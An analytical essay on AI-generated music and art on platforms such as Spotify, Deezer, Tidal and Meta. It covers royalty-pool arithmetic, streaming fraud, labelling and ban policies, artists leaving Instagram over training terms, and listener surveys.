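Most streaming services pay pro rata, dividing a shared pool of money according to each track's share of total streams (Mitchell, 2026, *Tidal Won't Ban AI Music, But It Won't Pay for It Either*). Spotify counts a play after 30 seconds. Since 2024, it has paid nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous year.

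Suppose the pool is $1,000,000 and listeners play 200 million streams. Each stream is worth half a cent, so an artist with 1 million streams gets $5,000. If AI tracks add 10 million streams, the pool is split across 210 million, and she gets about $4,762 for the same 1 million streams. If the AI streams replace human ones instead, the total and the rate stay the same. An artist who keeps all her streams still gets $5,000, but human artists together lose $50,000. That loss falls on the artists people stopped playing, perhaps a pianist who records quiet music for studying.

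| Case | Streams sharing the pool | Artist who keeps 1 million streams | All human artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI music | 200 million | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI adds 10 million streams | 210 million | $4,762 | $952,381 |
| AI replaces 10 million human streams | 200 million | $5,000 | $950,000 |
| AI replaces 10 million, but earns nothing | 190 million | $5,263 | $1,000,000 |

In the last case, the platform refuses to pay for AI streams and leaves the money in the pool. Human artists get the full $1,000,000 again, but it goes to those who kept their listeners, and the pianist is still worse off.

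The platform pays out $1,000,000 in every row, so it saves nothing by admitting AI songs. It would save money if it owned the songs or licensed them at a lower rate. Guadamuz expects cafés to save money in a similar way, by playing AI music that has no copyright and so requires no royalties.

Someone who programmed bots to play his own tracks 10 million times would take nearly $48,000 from this pool. Ten million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but 2,000 plays of each of 5,000 songs might not, and a song generator makes it easy to get that many. But this fraud depends on pooled payments as well as on AI. Since 2021 SoundCloud has paid some independent artists by dividing each listener's money among only the artists that listener played. Under that rule, a bot account can't take out more than somebody paid in.

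### Many uploads and little listening

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes unusually detailed figures. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) writes for the company that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks get only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the two figures apply to the same period, genuine listening to AI music could make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

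The gap between uploads and streams doesn't fairly measure how much listeners dislike AI music. The upload figure covers only new tracks, while the streams include the entire back catalogue, and most new songs by unknown people get few plays. Deezer has also kept AI tracks out of its recommendations since 2025, which must reduce their audience. A better test would compare AI and human tracks released in the same week by equally obscure accounts, with the same chance of being recommended.

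Deezer's totals are also hard to reconcile. It says it detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* puts the 2025 total at 13.4 million. That leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 118,000 a day, well above the 90,000 Deezer says it receives. Perhaps its software also found AI tracks among older uploads.

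Spotify's numbers, by contrast, count tracks it removed or stopped recommending, so they don't show how much AI music people hear there. In October it said that it had taken more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of its recommendations this year, and Houghton adds that it removed over 75 million in the last year. The headline of Paul (2026), *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, suggests that at least some of these were AI songs. But an earlier Spotify statement, *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION*, had already given the 75 million figure for a previous 12 months and called the tracks "spammy", which doesn't have to mean that AI made them. The October reports may be repeating that older number.

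AI music seems to reach many people in small amounts. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services in October, and that nearly 57 per cent of them already had fully AI-generated music in their playlists, counting anyone with even one such track among thousands. Deezer contrasts this with the 74 per cent of streaming users who think they have none, but that figure comes from a survey of different people.

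### Labels, demotions and bans

Music platforms tightened their rules on AI-made music in 2026. Stereogum's *Tidal Says It Won't Monetize AI-Generated Music* (2026) lists Bandcamp's ban in January, Apple Music's transparency tags in March and a new policy at Tidal in June. Tidal stopped paying royalties for songs made entirely by AI and began labelling them using detection software, according to AfterDawn's *Tidal stops paying AI music creators* (2026). Songs with even a small human contribution remained eligible for payment.

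On 24 November, Tidal announced a full ban on AI-generated music, within five months of the publication of *Tidal isn't banning AI music* (Chen, 2026). Tidal will delete about 27 million tracks and stop distributors from uploading wholly AI-made audio, according to *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026).

Deezer has been more cautious. It announced in July that it would delete AI tracks that are tied to fraud or have gone unplayed for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). The limit is six months, according to PCWPlus. Deezer also plans to add a switch by the end of the year that removes AI music from a user's search results.

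| Platform | Wholly AI-made music | Recommendations | Royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandcamp | Banned | None | None |
| Tidal | Banned, with deletions to follow | None | None since June |
| Deezer | Allowed, unless tied to fraud or long unplayed | Excluded | Paid on genuine streams |
| Spotify | Allowed, except spam and unauthorized voice clones | Excluded if the artist is an "AI Persona" or the track is spam | Paid on genuine streams |

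Spotify's main new label applies to artists rather than their music. Since mid-September, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles that appear to show a photorealistic person who doesn't exist. It leaves these artists out of its recommendations unless a listener follows them. Artists can declare themselves AI personas, and Spotify's reviewers also apply the badge, starting with profiles above a certain audience size. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) notes that artists can appeal.

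Under this rule, a guitarist who plays every note herself but hides behind a realistic AI-generated face could lose her recommendations, while a real singer who generates most of his songs can keep his and stay "Verified by Spotify". Houghton says Spotify does keep fully synthetic tracks off its editorial playlists. PPC Land's *spotify drops ai persona artists from recommendations in mid september* (2026) notes that the announcement came soon after the European Union's transparency rules for AI took effect on 2 August, and that the badge moves disclosure from the track to the profile.

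Spotify relies on voluntary credits to show how a song was made, and it says artists submit tens of thousands of them a day. Artists will probably be less eager to volunteer for the persona badge, because it leads to fewer recommendations and the credits don't. Apple Music and Amazon Music put more of the burden on distributors. Houghton says both services require distributors to provide tags and proof of consent for training data. Steam requires game developers to disclose AI content and lets buyers decide what to do about it.

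Detection software doesn't depend on honesty, but it can flag human work by mistake. If a service receives 90,000 human recordings a day and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it mislabels 900 a day. Such a mistake is embarrassing if the service only labels recordings, but much more serious if it deletes them. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta's "Made with AI" label was appearing on real photographs they had only retouched. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which is harder to dispute but tells viewers less.

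### What else the platforms sell

Some of these companies have a second business that affects how they talk about AI. Deezer licenses its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if the music industry sees AI songs mainly as a fraud problem. Its fraud figures may still be right, since it can see its own traffic, but outsiders can't check them.

Spotify is introducing an AI remix tool that uses music from artists who opt in. In the opinion piece *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, Kołodziej (2026) joked that Spotify seemed to regret that listeners were still sometimes "forced to hear a song as the artist intended". Spotify needs words to separate the AI music it sells from the AI music it suppresses, and "slop" and "authentic" do this well. The two kinds do differ, because the artists in the remix tool agreed to take part. But the words also imply a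 difference in quality, and an authorized remix can be made with as little care as spam.

Google owns YouTube, sells a video generator, and acknowledged in 2025 that it trains its models on some YouTube videos. In November 2026 it released a free tool for detecting AI-made pictures, video and sound, according to 凤凰网's *AI仿作播放5000万次，Meta条款风波下艺术家用删除账号投票* (2026), a Chinese account of CNN's reporting.

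Meta has the most direct interest, because it runs Facebook and Instagram, trains models on what people post there, and offers those models to the same people. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) lists the company's training sources as public web pages, licensed data and "information from Meta's products and services". That information probably includes work that photographers post as their portfolios.

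In 2026 Meta went further with an image generator called Muse Image. SunStar's *Meta uses your Instagram photos to train AI* reports that Meta opted public Instagram profiles in by default, so anyone could tag a profile and make new pictures from its photos. The feature uses a particular person's photos to make a particular picture, so it isn't training, despite the headline. Kaspersky's *Meta briefly let its AI train on Instagram posts… before backpedaling* reports that Meta later backed down.

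In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI also launched feeds made up entirely of AI video, Meta with Vibes and OpenAI with the Sora app. Such feeds appeal to the companies because they can supply the videos with their own software instead of waiting for film-makers.

### Artists leaving Instagram

BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) carries CNN's report on its November interviews with more than a dozen artists about AI on Meta's platforms. Matty Burnham, a British watercolor artist, found a Pinterest account that was making AI versions of his paintings and listing them through fake profiles on Shopify, Facebook and Instagram. He traced the account to Ho Chi Minh City but never learned who ran it. Andrew Scott, a painter in New York, wrote to someone who admitted using his work as the starting point for AI videos, one of which got 50 million views. When Scott explained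 how this hurt his livelihood, the person unfollowed him and continued.

Many of the artists leaving Facebook and Instagram blamed new terms that Meta had proposed for business accounts. Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026) quotes CNN's explanation that the terms would have let Meta collect material from websites linked to those accounts, including portfolios and online shops. Artists told CNN that Meta could then have trained models on this material.

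Meta's original terms let it use such websites to "train" its products, according to Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that on 16 October, a day after the terms became news, Meta removed the word "train" and limited the use to "advertising and business products". Meta then postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November, and on 5 November it paused them indefinitely. Removing the word may not have changed much, since a company could still argue that training an advertisement generator improves an advertising product.

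The terms that worried artists most are therefore not in force, but older ones are:

- Meta already trains on public posts. mttaggart, in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*, quotes a Meta privacy page that includes public posts and comments and excludes anything with a narrower audience.
- In 2024 only users in Europe and Brazil could opt out, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). Cole reports that people in Britain and the EU can still object to some uses.
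- The existing advertising terms let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training, as Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, points out.

Samantha Waldron, who co-founded a photography studio in Wisconsin, deleted its Facebook pages, turned its Instagram business account into a personal one and removed the links. That would have protected the studio's website from the proposed terms, but any photos she leaves public on Instagram are still available for training. Setting the account to private would protect them but also hide them from new clients. Meta has said it won't use deleted public posts in future training, but deleting an account can't remove what existing models have learned or stop an imitator who has already saved the pictures.

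InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram* (2026) notes that these platforms were the main way many artists found clients. Suppose a painter earns $30,000 a year, half of it from people who found her on Instagram. If a newsletter lets her keep a third of those buyers, leaving costs her $10,000 a year. Meta loses a few hundred pictures out of billions, and its model generates watercolors as well as before. She may reasonably leave on principle, but leaving to protect her income makes little financial sense unless a great many other artists leave too.

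Leaving is easiest for artists who were getting little from the platform, and Waldron said it was a relief. The number who stay is therefore a poor measure of how many accept the terms. Nancy Chen, a Canadian potter, posts videos of herself making the pieces she sells. The videos help show buyers that a person made the pieces, but she now worries that they are also good material for training AI.

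News publishers probably had more influence on Meta's retreat than artists did, although InternetUA credits pressure from the creative community. Courts in Norway and Brazil blocked the terms after media organizations sued, two American senators asked Meta to withdraw them, and Britain's competition authority opened an investigation. Artists also protested, and Megan Wimberley, who founded a group for women artists in Oklahoma, called for a posting boycott on 22 October. Artists benefited from the media organizations' lawsuits, which a painter usually can't afford to bring.

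### What audiences want to know

In the Deezer survey, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries, and 80 per cent wanted labels on both fully AI-made and AI-assisted music. Forty-one per cent of streaming users would filter out fully AI-generated music, while 61 per cent would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Many listeners apparently care more about how much AI contributes to a track than about whether the artist used it at all. Forty-five per cent found it acceptable for a favorite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, but 54 per cent found it unacceptable for that artist to make a whole track with little human involvement.

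Opinions also vary by country and change quickly. In Brazil 61 per cent thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 per cent overall. In the United States the share fell by 17 points in a year, to 37 per cent, even though the song generators improved during that time.

Deezer often cites a test from its 2025 survey in which 97 per cent of people couldn't tell two AI songs from one human song. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, random guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent of people passed. Either the scoring was stricter or the songs misled people, perhaps because listeners assume that most music is human. In either case, few people could identify AI songs by ear, so without labels they have little chance of acting on their preferences.

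Experiments with pictures suggest that labels change opinions. Horton, White and Iyengar found in 2023 that people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even if they couldn't tell it from human art. This complicates what Woodbridge and O'Hare call the "slop ceiling", the idea that audiences will tolerate AI work only above a certain quality. Better models can reach that quality, but they can't so easily overcome an objection to AI as the maker, so publishers of AI work will be tempted to leave the label off.

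### Whether a platform can impose a taste

Platforms can easily stop people from finding something, but it is much less clear whether their recommendations can make people like it. Burnham says that AI art accounts on Facebook have hundreds of thousands of followers, and that these followers believe they are following real artists. Facebook may therefore have created an audience for these pictures without creating any liking for AI art, and labeling the pictures as AI-made might lose much of that audience. Sora would have been a fairer test because everybody knew its videos were AI-made, but a shortage of chips seems to have helped end it, so its closure doesn't show that people were bored.

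Music services host more AI music than ever but mostly try to keep it away from listeners, the opposite of what the argument about techno-positivism would lead one to expect. They depend on licences from record companies and on subscribers who say they want human artists, and both could punish a service that reversed this policy. A Tidal customer who misses AI songs can subscribe to Spotify for a similar price. Leaving Instagram is much harder for a painter, because her clients would have to move too.

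Platforms probably have the most influence when people don't choose the music themselves. A fan who wants a particular singer will search for her and won't accept a substitute, however the platform ranks its results. Someone who asks for calm piano while working will take whatever comes next, and may never check who made it. A service that owned AI piano music could save on royalties by playing it to these listeners. Pianists would object, but few listeners would complain.
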